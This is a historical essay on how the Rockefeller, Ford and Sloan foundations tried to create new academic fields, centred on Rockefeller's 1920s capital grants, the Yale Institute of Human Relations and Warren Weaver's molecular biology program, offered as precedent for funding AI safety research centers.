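# Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan as precedents for founding AI safety research centers

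## What a foundation does when it tries to create a field

The Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan foundations are American charities, each built on an industrial fortune, that spent part of their money in the twentieth century trying to create new academic fields. This kind of spending is usually called field-building, and it aims to give a young subject researchers, institutions, training, journals and a recognized name. From the 1930s Rockefeller paid for work on the physics and chemistry of living cells, later called molecular biology. Ford backed the "behavioral sciences" in the 1950s and, over a longer period, arms control centers and area studies, which combine the study of one world region's language, history, politics and economics. In the 1970s Sloan took up cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others.

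Some funders now want to create fields around two young subjects, AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against their developers' intentions. AI governance is research and policy work on how governments and companies should control AI. Both were tiny in 2015. Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025), the funder that did most to enlarge them, commissioned case studies of earlier philanthropy to learn how such efforts had worked, according to its *History of Philanthropy*.

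### How an endowed foundation works

A donor transfers ownership of shares or cash to a new legal body. A board of trustees holds and invests the money, and spends the income, and sometimes part of the capital, on purposes its charter allows. The trustees appoint a president, who oversees the program officers. Each program officer finds, evaluates and recommends grants in one area, which the trustees then approve or reject.

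The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1933* (1934) describes a board of nineteen trustees, chaired by the founder's son, that met in full twice that year, in April and December. A smaller executive committee met seven times to carry out what the board had agreed. Five directors, including Warren Weaver in the natural sciences, ran the divisions and acted as program officers. The historian Robert Kohler writes in *The Management of Science* that this arrangement became awkward once the foundation turned to research, because trustees with experience in law or business were voting large sums for subjects in which they had no expertise, and officers explained little to them in advance. The board formally made the decisions, but much of the choosing happened before proposals reached it.

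A foundation with a large endowment can have little left to spend on new work. At the end of 1933, Rockefeller had $43.2 million set aside for grants but had already promised $40.2 million of it, leaving $3.0 million for anything new.

Unlike most other funders, foundation trustees answer to no voters, customers or shareholders, so they can back a slow or unfashionable subject for twenty years or drop it suddenly. Before the Second World War, this freedom mattered more than the foundations' share of science spending would suggest. Kohler notes that government and industry spent more, but they designed and carried out that research themselves, and an academic who wanted outside support usually looked to a foundation.

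The same freedom made people suspicious. John D. Rockefeller first sought a federal charter, and his advisers accepted amendments over three years of negotiation, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Beyond Charity*, but the bill died in the Senate. Some editorial writers thought the project a cynical attempt to improve the family's image, according to Newsday's *Rockefeller Foundation marks 100 years*, although New York's legislators then approved a state charter unanimously. The law now answers part of the complaint by requiring American foundations to report what they have done. But the Ford Foundation conceded in a published review of its methods that outsiders can see much less of how it works.

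### Three fortunes

The conversions below adjust each sum for the rise in consumer prices up to August 2026, using the yearly averages in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* and the August figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). They are rough guides, since scientists' pay and the price of laboratories have not changed at the same rate as consumer prices.

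Rockefeller made his money from Standard Oil, and his fortune had reached roughly a billion dollars by 1913, when the Rockefeller Foundation was chartered, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*. He gave the foundation $35 million at the start and $65 million a year later, together about $3.4 billion in present dollars. At the end of 1933, when Weaver's program was getting under way, its balance sheet totaled $198.7 million ($5.2 billion today). It paid out $14.8 million that year ($383 million today). Public health was the largest item, so the natural sciences received only a modest share.

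Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000, shortly after Congress had raised estate taxes. EBSCO's *Ford Foundation Is Established* connects the founding to the tax increase, explaining that a foundation let the family manage its assets and keep control of the Ford Motor Company. The bequests of Edsel and Henry, who died in 1943 and 1947, made it the largest philanthropy in the world, according to the foundation.

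Estimates of the Ford Foundation's wealth in the 1950s depend on how its shares in the Ford Motor Company are valued. When the foundation first opened its books early in the decade, Time reported assets of $492.7 million, mostly 3,089,908 non-voting shares at $135 each. Those shares total $417 million, the same book value the journalist Dwight Macdonald cited for 1954. Macdonald estimated from the company's earnings that the true value was at least $2.5 billion. That is about $31 billion in today's dollars, nearly twice the $16 billion endowment the foundation now reports. In 1954 it spent just under $68 million ($850 million today), four times what Rockefeller normally spent in a year.

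Alfred P. Sloan Jr., chief executive of General Motors until 1946, established his foundation in 1934, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Who Was Alfred P. Sloan, Jr*. In 1937 he gave it $10 million, according to EBSCO, or $233 million today. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Sloan Foundation* describes how the foundation first concentrated on economic education and research, moved partly into medicine after the war, and widened its interests to science, technology and social problems in the late 1960s. The entry puts the endowment above $1 billion in 1998, a little over $2 billion in present dollars. The cognitive science program began between 1937 and 1998, when Sloan was probably the smallest of the three funders in real terms.

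### Who chooses the work

Macdonald described the Ford Foundation as a body of money "completely surrounded by people who want some." An officer can spend a career answering them. Rockefeller declined 920 applications in 1936, according to Time's *Fosdick's First*. Responsive grantmaking means choosing among the proposals that others bring. In active grantmaking, the funder decides what ought to exist and looks for people to create it.

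A foundation also chooses the form of its grants. A capital grant pays for buildings or endowment, which the receiving institution then controls. A project grant pays for a stated piece of research that the funder picks, usually over a few years.

Suppose a foundation has $3 million for the study of sleep. It could give the whole sum to one university to endow a sleep institute. At 4 percent, the endowment would yield $120,000 a year indefinitely, and the foundation would have no real decisions to make after choosing the university. Or it could make ten project grants of $100,000 a year for three years. A responsive officer would announce the program, receive perhaps sixty proposals and pick ten. An active officer might believe that nobody is studying the chemistry of the sleeping brain, tour the laboratories, introduce a chemist to a physiologist, and mention what sort of application the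 trustees would welcome.

| Decision | $3 million endowment | Ten responsive project grants | Ten active project grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money goes | Trustees, on the officer's advice | Officer, from among the applicants | Officer, who seeks people out |
| What to study | The institute's director and staff | The applicants | The officer in outline, the scientists in detail |
| Whom to employ | The university | The scientists | The scientists, whom the officer has picked |
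| Whether to go on after year three | The university | Officer and trustees | Officer and trustees |

Real cases don't fit the table neatly. A funder who decides that the world needs a sleep institute and then looks for a university to house it is active until the agreement is signed, but has little say afterwards. Either kind of funding can support a center, meaning a research unit with its own director and budget.

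Responsive grantmaking also influences what people choose to study. Raymond Fosdick, the lawyer and trustee who later became Rockefeller's president, pointed out in 1934 that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, many institutions would become enthusiastic about it. Having funds, he wrote, "carries with it power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour." Some of those sixty sleep proposals would come from people who became interested in sleep only after the announcement.

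Kohler argues that Rockefeller's trustees liked capital grants in the 1920s because the university allocated the money, so nobody could accuse the foundation of dictating to scientists. A foundation that makes project grants gives up that protection in return for influence. Project grants also cost more to run, because someone on the staff has to know enough science to tell a good project from a bad one.

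### What a field needs, and which parts are for sale

A working field has problems people can make progress on, methods for tackling them, trained people, jobs for those people, journals, a name that outsiders recognize, and continuing funding. In *New Report on Early Field Growth*, a set of brief case studies for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) concluded that the obvious things to fund (workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, centers) often work. But some parts of a field are much easier to create with money than others.

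Training and equipment are easy for a foundation to provide. In 1936 alone Rockefeller paid for 700 fellowships. It also gave the University of Wisconsin $27,500 for an ultracentrifuge, a machine that measures the weights of molecules by spinning them at very high speed, and MIT $85,000 for a differential analyzer, a mechanical computer for engineering problems. Publications are nearly as easy to fund. The foundation's payments for 1933 include $75,913 toward *Biological Abstracts* and $52,468 toward *Social Science Abstracts*, periodicals that summarized other people's papers. Such subsidies cover printing costs, but the quality of the papers depends on the scientists.

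Creating jobs is harder for a foundation than training people, because a department must be willing to employ each trained person for thirty years, mostly at its own expense. A foundation can endow chairs, but they are expensive and a field needs many of them. It can easily print the field's name on a program, but the name is worth little until researchers use it for their own departments and degrees. No grant can make a research problem tractable. At most, it can give able people time to look for one that is.

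A new field also needs goodwill from neighboring sciences, and funding may even make that goodwill harder to win. Muehlhauser found that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology plausibly stunted their fields' growth by courting the public before they had done much scientific work and by disparaging established scientists in neighboring fields.

Finally, a field needs continuing money. An endowment can keep one institute open more or less forever, but no private endowment pays for a whole field once it has grown. The field then needs a successor funder, meaning a government, company or other donor that takes over when the first patron leaves. The first patron can try to recruit a successor but cannot appoint one.

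### Paying for a field, hastening it, causing it

Histories of foundations easily confuse three claims: that the funder paid for a field's early work, that the field arrived sooner because of the money, and, most boldly, that there would have been no field without it. Financial records can show whether the first is true, but the other two require an estimate of the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant.

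Twenty years after the sleep grants, sleep research is thriving and six of the ten grantees are its leading figures, which shows that the officer had good taste. But a good officer seeks out the ablest people with the most promising ideas, and they are also the most likely to have found money elsewhere. If a government agency began funding sleep research four years after the foundation did, and would have supported eight of the ten, then the foundation gave eight scientists a four-year head start and paid for whatever the other two managed to do. That may be well worth $3 million, but it is far less than creating the field.

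Outside events also make it hard to isolate a funder's effect. Muehlhauser distinguishes growth caused by deliberate effort from growth caused by changes such as a shift in geopolitics. When a program coincides with a war or a new instrument, people tend to credit it with the effects of that event as well as its own. Better evidence would come from what grantees were already planning before the foundation approached them, how rejected applicants fared, and countries where the field grew without the funder. Collections of success stories are weak evidence of a funder's effect. Open Philanthropy chose its cases because they looked, at first glance, like strong examples of philanthropic impact, which is a sensible way to look for ideas but cannot show how often the same methods failed.

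A funder may also have caused particular features of a field rather than the field itself. Sleep research, for example, might have emerged anyway, but one foundation officer's preferences might explain why it was based in chemistry departments, why it paired chemists with physiologists and what its journals were called. Claims about such features are easier to test than claims about whole fields, because letters and grant files often show who proposed what, and when.

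## Rockefeller money before Weaver, 1913–1932: strong universities and a troubled institute

Between 1913 and 1932 the Rockefeller charities put tens of millions of dollars into science and tried hard not to choose the research. The money reached universities through several boards that the family had set up at different times, each with its own head, budget and policies.

| Board | Founded | Main work in the 1920s |
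|---|---|---|
| General Education Board | 1903 | American colleges and, from 1923, university science |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 1913 | Public health and medical education |
| Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial | 1918 | Charities for women and children, then social science |
| International Education Board | 1923 | Natural science, in the US and abroad |

John D. Rockefeller also paid for an institute of medical research, whose department heads worked on whatever problems they thought important. So his advisers were willing to support research, but they objected to choosing it for scientists who worked for somebody else.

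### Why the boards left the choice to others

The trustees disliked planning on principle, according to Kohler, and they had reason to fear being accused of dictating to scientists. In April 1914 strikers died in the "Ludlow massacre" at a Colorado mine in which the Rockefellers had a financial interest, and the foundation hastily commissioned a study of industrial relations. The study drew public scrutiny and political denunciation, as Craver recounts in *Patronage and the Directions of Research in Economics*. For years afterwards the foundation avoided economic and social questions. Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (Minerva, 1978) lists some of the plans the foundation scrapped, including work on "heredity and vice" and a commission on economic problems.

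Rockefeller officials also had reasons other than fear of criticism to oppose research grants. Jerome Greene, an early foundation official, rejected them in 1913 because he expected the foundation to have too little influence over the scientists who received them. Wycliffe Rose and Abraham Flexner, two of the most powerful officers of the 1920s, thought that grants to individual investigators were academic charity, and that a great fortune had a responsibility to society as a whole. When the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked for just $50,000 to spend on such grants in 1916, the foundation refused.

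The boards therefore kept to capital grants. Individuals could win fellowships, but committees of the National Research Council, a scientists' organization, picked the fellows.

Kohler estimates that Rockefeller philanthropies spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences from 1913 to 1933, and that all but a tiny fraction went to plant and endowment. The General Education Board spent $12.2 million on natural science in the United States, with 98 percent going to nine institutions. It earmarked 1.1 percent, or about $134,000, for research. The International Education Board spent $16 million on natural science between 1923 and 1929, of which 1.6 percent went directly to research. Two institutions received 98 percent of what it spent in the United States. Medical schools received $28.1 million between 1914 and 1932, but only $60,000 went to research as such before 1929. These parts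 add up to $56 million, so the $45 million total must leave something out, but that discrepancy matters less than the consistently small share that went directly to research.

The argument for concentrating money in nine universities was that it would make strong universities stronger and turn them into models for their regions, and that rivalry would then stimulate the progressive institutions and eliminate the weak. Choosing the nine was a very large decision, but it attracted less suspicion than choosing nine experiments would have, because the universities already had their reputations. Kohler makes a similar point about individuals, arguing that selecting "the best men" intruded on the judgments of scientists even though it did not appear to.

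### Rose and Ruml

Rose described his policy as making "the peaks higher." He had been a philosophy professor before he led the Rockefeller campaign against hookworm in the American South. When he took over the General Education Board in 1923, the Rockefellers created the International Education Board at his insistence and gave it $28 million. He surprised everyone by becoming an enthusiast for the physical sciences.

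Rose's predecessor, Wallace Buttrick, had chosen which universities to fund. Rose chose departments within a university, and the foundation's officers in the 1930s chose individual projects. Each step involved the funder more closely in the research and drew objections from someone who had accepted the previous step. Flexner complained that a separate program for science disrupted universities, where science and the arts belonged to one faculty. Rose later deplored the selection of projects as interference with scientific genius.

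Beardsley Ruml, a psychologist in his twenties, became director of the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial in 1922. In a memorandum that year he complained that university social scientists relied on secondhand observation, documents and anecdotes. He thought they taught too much and had few means of collecting and tabulating data. He proposed to pay for clerical and statistical help, equipment, books, fellowships and publications.

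With Ludlow in mind, Ruml also drafted twelve principles, six of them meant to keep the Memorial out of politics. One ruled out funding any group that mainly advocated specific legislation, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. He gave most of the Memorial's money as block grants lasting three to five years. The university had to formally request the grant, and it chose the research problems and the staff.

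This was formally responsive grantmaking, but Craver shows that Ruml traveled widely, met leading academics informally and encouraged them to develop the kind of program he wanted to support. Universities that ignored his encouragement got little. One of his advisers reported in 1924 that the economists at Cambridge were "not at all anxious to grow" and recommended doing nothing there. The Memorial dropped its idea for a sociology chair at Cambridge when the university showed no interest, but went ahead with a chair in political science because administrators preferred it.

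By 1929 the Memorial had spent about $40 million, close to $800 million in today's money, and more than half had gone to social science. The Rockefeller Archive Center lists the main recipients:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| University of Chicago | $3.4 million |
| Brookings Institution | $2.8 million |
| Social Science Research Council | $2.7 million |
| Columbia University | $1.4 million |
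| London School of Economics | $1.25 million |
| Harvard University | $1.2 million |

The Chicago political scientist Charles Merriam and others had formed the Social Science Research Council only in 1923, to coordinate research across disciplines. Edwin Embree, a Rockefeller officer who admired and resented Ruml, wrote that Ruml "succeeded in giving away $25,000,000 before he could be stopped."

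### Whether the money changed social science

American social science did become more empirical and more quantitative, but Ruml may not deserve the credit. Stephen Turner questioned whether such changes can be attributed to funders in a chapter on the Rockefeller case, *Does Funding Produce Its Effects?* (1999). *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, a study of the Ford Foundation's influence on political science, cites the chapter as a skeptical assessment of whether foundations can influence academic disciplines at all.

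Much in Craver's history supports skepticism about how far the Memorial's money changed economics. The Memorial picked institutions that already fitted its aims or were willing to move toward them. The founders of the London School of Economics had wanted an economics based on collecting and examining facts long before Ruml arrived with $1.25 million, so the school's later empirical work is weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind. Cambridge got almost nothing and remained more eminent in economics than the London School. Ruml's colleague Lawrence Frank intended the Memorial's fellowships to free young scholars from "traditional conceptual thinking" and a priori generalization. Yet the fellows who became famous in economics included Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, and Ludwig von Mises, who is remembered for arguing that economics is an a priori science. The Memorial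 was good at identifying talented people, but it is hard to see these careers as the effect it was trying to produce.

The best reply is that the Memorial's money sustained institutions. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the National Bureau of Economic Research, which did early work on business cycles and national income, owes much of its survival to ten years of steady support from the Memorial. At the London School of Economics, the grants paid for buildings, a better library and full-time teachers. The archive is the foundation's own, so it isn't neutral, but these claims are narrow and can be checked against account books. There was also no obvious replacement for the money since, as Kohler notes, the leading scientific bodies had failed to find a way to bring public funds into university research. Ruml probably decided where and how soon a good deal of empirical social science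 was done, but the evidence that he changed what social scientists believed is much weaker.

Historians also disagree about Ruml's aims. Martin Bulmer, in a dispute with Donald Fisher that Turner describes in *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility*, held that the Memorial's aims were primarily scientific, not political. Ruml's methods could support either view, because he let universities choose their own research but talked with them at length before they chose.

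### The Institute of Human Relations at Yale

Block grants worked fairly well when the recipient only had to do more of what it already did. At Yale, though, Rockefeller tried to use one to get departments to do something new together.

James Rowland Angell, Yale's president, wanted an institute that would join the biological and social sciences in a single study of human behavior. He was well placed to ask for one, since he had been a trustee of the General Education Board and Ruml had once been his assistant. In January 1929 the Rockefeller Foundation granted Yale $4.5 million over ten years, or nearly $90 million in today's money. The grant covered a building, psychiatry and patient care, psychology, child development, social science and primate research. Time reported that each department would contribute to the common study and that Yale did not intend to reorganize them.

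Pooley, in *A "Not Particularly Felicitous" Phrase* (2016), judges that the institute failed on its own terms in its first five years because the money went straight to individual departments and programs, and because the senior scholars were apparently indifferent to interdisciplinary work. These causes reinforced each other. A professor with a reputation and a research agenda had little reason to learn another discipline's vocabulary, and he lost nothing by declining, since his department already had its share of the money.

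Mark May, an educational psychologist, became the institute's executive secretary in 1930. In a report from the summer of 1932, quoted in *Mark A. May* (Bryson, 2015), he estimated that about 80 percent of the funds supported projects "only loosely or remotely related" to one another. It was also unclear who belonged to the staff.

May first tried to unite the researchers by proposing that they all study the residents of New Haven, so that a psychiatrist and a sociologist would at least be studying the same families. To lead the work he tried to recruit Robert Lynd, co-author of *Middletown*, a famous study of an American town. Lynd doubted that his research could hold so many unrelated projects together, and asked to visit twice a week for a year before deciding. The institute's executive committee refused. A group began the New Haven studies without him, but the common subject didn't give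 the clinicians and the social scientists a reason to cooperate, and by May's account they never got as far as studying the same individuals.

By 1935 the foundation's officers were openly unhappy. According to one account, Edmund Day, who ran its social science division, suggested that Yale return the money if it could not produce a coherent program. May became director that April and took control of a flexible research fund, which he later said was $100,000 a year. He first asked the senior faculty to agree on a plan. When they would not, he built the program around younger researchers, who learned each other's methods in regular evening seminars, and he refused money for projects that did not fit. "I was a damn tyrant!" he told an interviewer after he retired. He eventually cut off funding for the anthropologist Edward Sapir, one of the most distinguished scholars involved.

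A Rockefeller officer who visited in October recorded in his *Memo of Interviews Re. Institute of Human Relations, New Haven* (1937) that May had found jobs for 14 men who did not fit the program, and that they had left. The officer also proposed moving psychiatry into the medical school's budget and considering an endowment for it later. The institute's other work received a final grant of $700,000 over ten years. The yearly amount was less than a sixth of the original, but this exaggerates the cut because the first grant had also paid for psychiatry and a building.

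The overhaul did produce a coherent program, centered on the psychologist Clark Hull, who hoped to derive human behavior from mathematical laws of learning. His colleagues tried to fit psychoanalysis into the scheme. Their best-known joint work, *Frustration and Aggression*, appeared in 1939. May's later history of the institute describes early confusion followed by the success of Hull's approach. Bryson doubts that version because May's own reports from the 1930s describe other programs that might have prevailed and whose themes survived in the later work.

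Pooley writes that later experiments undercut most of the laws in Hull's theory, and that the institute was already in decline when Rockefeller's money ended in 1949. Yale's regular departments eventually absorbed it, according to SNAC's *Institute of Human Relations, Yale University, records circa 1928-1963*. But five of the institute's psychologists became presidents of the American Psychological Association, and one of them, Donald Marquis, may have brought the phrase "behavioral sciences" from Yale to the Ford Foundation.

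Central control evidently ended the incoherence. But the original plan had promised a union of law, medicine, biology and the social sciences, and the institute became mostly a school of experimental psychology. In hindsight, it would have been better to appoint the director and give him the budget in 1929, before the departments came to regard the money as theirs. Even then, somebody would have needed a good idea for unifying the sciences of behavior, and it isn't clear that anyone had one.

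### Why the method ran out

The capital grants had helped to create universities too large for Rockefeller to influence in the same way. By the mid-1920s eight private universities had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million, and large state universities received yearly appropriations equal to the income on an endowment of $100 million or more. According to Kohler, Raymond Fosdick wrote in 1927 that the boards' money was "relatively insignificant" beside the cost of higher education. Fosdick also warned that the boards were in danger of "dying from the neck up" as universities hired away their best officers.

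Meanwhile the boards got in each other's way. Embree recalled discussing biology at Cambridge in 1926 while one colleague discussed medicine there, another the natural sciences, and a representative of Ruml's the social sciences. Recipients sometimes mistook one board's promises for another's.

Fosdick spent most of 1927 trying to divide the work. A single board for all of education would be unwieldy, but separating colleges from graduate schools would cut subjects in half. That October he met Ruml, Embree and a third officer, all of whom were losing influence, and they suggested dividing the work by function instead. Within about two weeks he had a similar plan, with one body to advance and apply knowledge and another to deal with teaching. Kohler infers from the timing and the close resemblance that the meeting gave Fosdick the idea.

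The 1928 reorganization gathered most of the boards' programs into a single Rockefeller Foundation, with an endowment of $225 million and an income of about $8 million a year. It had divisions for the natural sciences, medical sciences, social sciences, humanities and medical education. Supporting university research made sense because industry already paid for much of physics and chemistry, and government for agriculture and public health. Fosdick never spelled out this reasoning, and Kohler thinks the result could easily have been different. With a more skillful advocate, for example, medical research might have become the foundation's main business. Rose and Flexner bitterly opposed the new policy, and both retired that year.

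The trustees, still wary of ambitious officers, warned them in October 1928 against "grandiose, comprehensive plans" but in the same instructions urged them to take the initiative in proposing research. Day did so fairly quickly. He preferred grants for particular projects to Ruml's block grants, and by 1930 more than a third of the social science money was going to work on economic stabilization and related hazards, as Craver reports.

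The natural sciences division carried on much as before, under four temporary or short-lived heads. Kohler calculates that 67 percent of the $11.9 million it spent between 1929 and 1932 was still capital investment. Grants to individual researchers totaled $368,000 and went mostly to Europeans whom the foundation knew through Rose. The division had the authority to choose research projects for several years before Warren Weaver arrived in 1932 and began to use that authority on a large scale.

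## Warren Weaver's program at Rockefeller, 1932–1951

The new natural sciences division took more than three years to find a lasting director. Max Mason, a mathematical physicist, ran it from 1928 until he became the foundation's president, and two officers from medical education then filled in. In September 1930 Mason hired Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but Spoehr resigned within a year. Mason next looked among physical scientists and, as Kohler recounts, in the autumn of 1931 chose Warren Weaver, his former student and colleague at the University of Wisconsin.

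Weaver was 37, chaired Wisconsin's mathematics department and had written a textbook on electromagnetism with Mason. According to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, he was reluctant to leave Wisconsin, but he had never seen New York and Mason was offering a free trip. He told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and that they should pay to bring the methods and machines of physics into it. He also said he was the wrong man for the job because he had no training in biology. They elected him anyway, in January 1932. Weaver later wrote that he had lacked the "creative spark" of a good researcher and had already risen about as far as he could in mathematics. He also thought that quantum mechanics was a passing fad.

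Kohler shows that Weaver's idea for biology was already common at the time. Geneticists expected the next big advance to be a chemical understanding of the gene, chemists were already isolating hormones, and a few physicists were predicting a quantum revolution in biology. Weaver had the advantage of being an outsider with no discipline to defend. He thought of biology as a set of large problems that people could attack from any direction, which suited trustees who already distrusted academic departments. In 1930, one of them had asked whether it wasn't time to forget names like physics, chemistry and pathology and scramble "the whole thing."

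Weaver explained his reasoning in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958). Physicists before 1900, he wrote, had mastered problems with two variables, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. They then learned to handle billions of variables by working with averages. Nobody can track fifteen balls around a billiard table, but with millions of balls it becomes easy to calculate how often one hits the rail. Living things fall between these cases. They involve a moderate number of interlocking factors, so removing one part changes the rest. A heart, unlike a watch spring, behaves differently once it is taken out. Weaver called this "organized complexity" and thought that biology needed special help with it, whereas physics would advance without any. He developed this vocabulary in the 1940s, so he could not have explained the idea to the trustees as neatly in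 1932. But a memorandum they considered in early 1933 already contained the practical conclusion that knowledge of inanimate forces had advanced further than knowledge of living ones.

### A broad plan and a lean year

Weaver's first detailed plan, from the autumn of 1932, covered most of natural science. Its major sections were the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes," the same three sciences applied to the earth and atmosphere, genetics, and quantitative psychology. Its minor sections were the structure of matter, physical and colloid chemistry, and probability and statistics. Mason cut psychology and all the minor sections. He merged genetics into vital processes and made earth science a low priority. The trustees dropped earth science in 1934 after a few small grants.

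Money was a large part of the reason. The yield on the foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59 percent of book value in 1929 to 4.21 percent in 1933, and the cost of winding up programs from the 1920s was about to peak. The division nominally had about $2 million a year, or $52 million in today's money. But for a while the foundation barred grants of more than one year, and by the end of 1933 Weaver had made only five grants of the new kind, with budgets totaling $185,000. So the program's narrow focus, which later looked like strategy, was partly a result of the Depression. Weaver also had to give up the subjects he knew best and was left with the one he knew least. Kohler thinks the cuts helped, because the dropped fields would probably have distracted him.

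At first Weaver relied on Alan Gregg, the experienced head of the medical sciences division, who was building a program in psychiatry and brain research. In December 1933 they presented their work to the trustees as a single program covering psychiatry, hormones, vitamins, sex biology, embryology, genetics and spectroscopy, the study of matter through the light it absorbs or gives off. They called much of it "psychobiology." Gregg would handle work that was nearly ready for doctors to use, and Weaver the sciences that needed more development first.

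This arrangement protected Weaver's program politically. Many people blamed science and machinery for the Depression, and some wanted a moratorium on research until society had caught up. Kohler doubts that the trustees would have paid for physical science as such in 1933 or 1934. Weaver used the public mood to argue for biology. In a report of February 1934, he held out the prospect of treatments for glandular disorders, a psychology that anyone could use every day, rational control of sex, and the breeding of "superior men."

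The program changed its name several times while its central idea stayed the same. The name "vital processes" confused people, so in 1934 the trustees urged Weaver to call the program "experimental biology," which he also found misleading. The foundation's annual report for 1938 opened its natural science section with sixteen pages headed "Molecular Biology," probably the first use of the term, according to Rees. By then Weaver had been making grants in the field for five years.

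### The project grant

Weaver originally planned to combine fellowships, small grants of $100 to $1,000 for former fellows, and larger institutional grants that university committees would divide among their own scientists. The financial crisis of 1933–34 forced him to suspend the institutional grants and most of the small ones. He came to rely mainly on medium-sized project grants, which he had thought of as a provisional compromise between the two.

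A typical grant was about $6,700 a year ($170,000 today), usually for three years. It went to one scientist or a group, normally to apply a physical technique to a biological problem. Often a physicist or chemist worked with a biologist. The university paid the overheads.

According to Kohler, the grants suited everyone at the foundation. They were large enough that the trustees did not complain about money being spread too thinly, and small enough not to look extravagant. Each grant required a separate decision, so Weaver could choose projects carefully and often influence them discreetly before they reached the board. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects.

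| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry and biophysics | 16 |
| Physiology and embryology | 10 |
| Endocrinology and nutrition | 7 |
| Genetics | 6 |

Of the 39 projects, 31 were in the United States and eight were in Europe. Six of the European projects were in biochemistry. Genetics, which most people would now put at the center of molecular biology, had the fewest projects. If all 39 had cost the usual amount, the total would have been around $260,000 a year, a small fraction of the division's nominal budget.

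To choose well, Weaver had to learn whose opinion to trust in about eight disciplines. He began by relying on committees of the National Research Council, but as he gained confidence he looked for applicants himself. By the Rockefeller Foundation's count, he and three full-time officers made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries in the first three years, or more than three visits a week. The officers filled notebooks with what they saw and looked for connections between laboratories. Much of the work was persuasion, because few physicists or chemists were working on biological problems and those few seldom knew each other. These figures come from a guide that recommends network-building to other funders, and according to the guide, the details of Weaver's method remain in his papers. Still, so many visits suggest that a program of fairly small grants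 took a lot of labor.

Weaver also benefited from the work of earlier Rockefeller officers. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research* describes how the boards paid for physics institutes and fellowships in Europe and America in the 1920s. Many of the people Weaver wanted already knew the foundation as a patron. A funder without that history would have found it harder to get a hearing in 312 laboratories.

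### Centrifuges, isotopes and crystals

One early grant went to the chemist Theodor Svedberg at Uppsala to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. When Svedberg spun a protein solution fast enough, the molecules drifted outward, while diffusion tended to spread them out again. By measuring both movements, he could calculate how much the molecules weighed. Weaver understood the machine better than most officers could have, because he and Mason had published its basic mathematical theory in 1924. The foundation later paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States, including the one at Wisconsin. Weaver was supporting a tool that biologists in many places could use, whatever they were studying.

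In 1934 Weaver made a grant to Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University for experiments with heavy water. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that behaves chemically much like the ordinary form but can be told apart from it with instruments. A biochemist can put deuterium into a fat, feed the fat to an animal and later find out where the marked atoms have gone. Without the marker, the biochemist couldn't distinguish molecules that came from the food from those already in the body. Hans Clarke, Rudolf Schoenheimer and others built a very successful line of research on this method.

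A grant in Copenhagen supported the kind of collaboration between disciplines that Weaver hoped for. The physicist Niels Bohr, the chemist George de Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh used radioactive isotopes to follow substances through living organisms. Radiation reveals where the radioactive atoms are, so the experimenter needs only tiny quantities.

Mason had made a grant in 1930, before Weaver arrived, to Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), for his work in X-ray crystallography. This technique uses the pattern of X-rays scattered by a crystal to work out how its atoms are arranged, and Mason hoped it might eventually be useful in biology. Under Weaver, funding for Caltech grew far beyond the scale of a project grant. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Confidential Monthly Report* (1949), sent to the trustees that January, lists $1,240,865 in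 grants to Caltech, enough for about sixty project grants at $6,700 a year for three years. Weaver also listed Caltech among the institutions that had received support for a whole group of scientists with no specified set of projects. With his strongest grantees, he returned to something like the block grants of the 1920s, but after years of watching the people who would spend the money.

In a 1936 assessment of his own results, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had simply produced more research of the existing kind. But he thought that some work would not have happened without the program, citing Pauling, the Copenhagen group and several others as the best evidence. Even in these cases, he wrote, the success was more potential than actual. He was reporting to the people who set his budget, so his admission is more persuasive than his claim that the program made new work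 possible. Kohler does find real changes of direction in biochemistry. Few of the biochemistry grantees were biochemists in the usual academic sense, and the older leaders of the American discipline were absent. Weaver thought that outsiders were doing the most promising work, and by the end of the decade some of them had become a new generation of biochemists who knew how to use isotopes and ultracentrifuges.

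### The 1934 appraisal

In December 1933, before most of these results came in, the trustees approved the program without apparent controversy, but at the same meeting they appointed a committee under Raymond Fosdick to reconsider the whole foundation's direction. One trustee, Ernest Hopkins, wrote that he was "definitely agnostic" about investing in knowledge for the future when civilization might not last long enough to use it. He wanted to spend much of the money on a study of crime.

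Fosdick asked a group of scientists for their views on vital processes. Mason had nominated academic biologists, but Fosdick made Simon Flexner, the director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, the chairman. Kohler suspects that Fosdick picked him because Flexner was known to dislike the foundation's programs.

Flexner disliked the program. He argued that a plan of this kind would exclude some research and tempt scientists into other work for the grants, whether or not the problem interested them. He also disputed that the program was new, since the methods of physics and chemistry were general tools. He found "something anomalous" in mathematicians and physicists dominating research in biology and medicine, and he thought the officers were too "sold" on their own scheme to be neutral. He said he would have approved parts of the program, but not the whole, if he had been a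 trustee.

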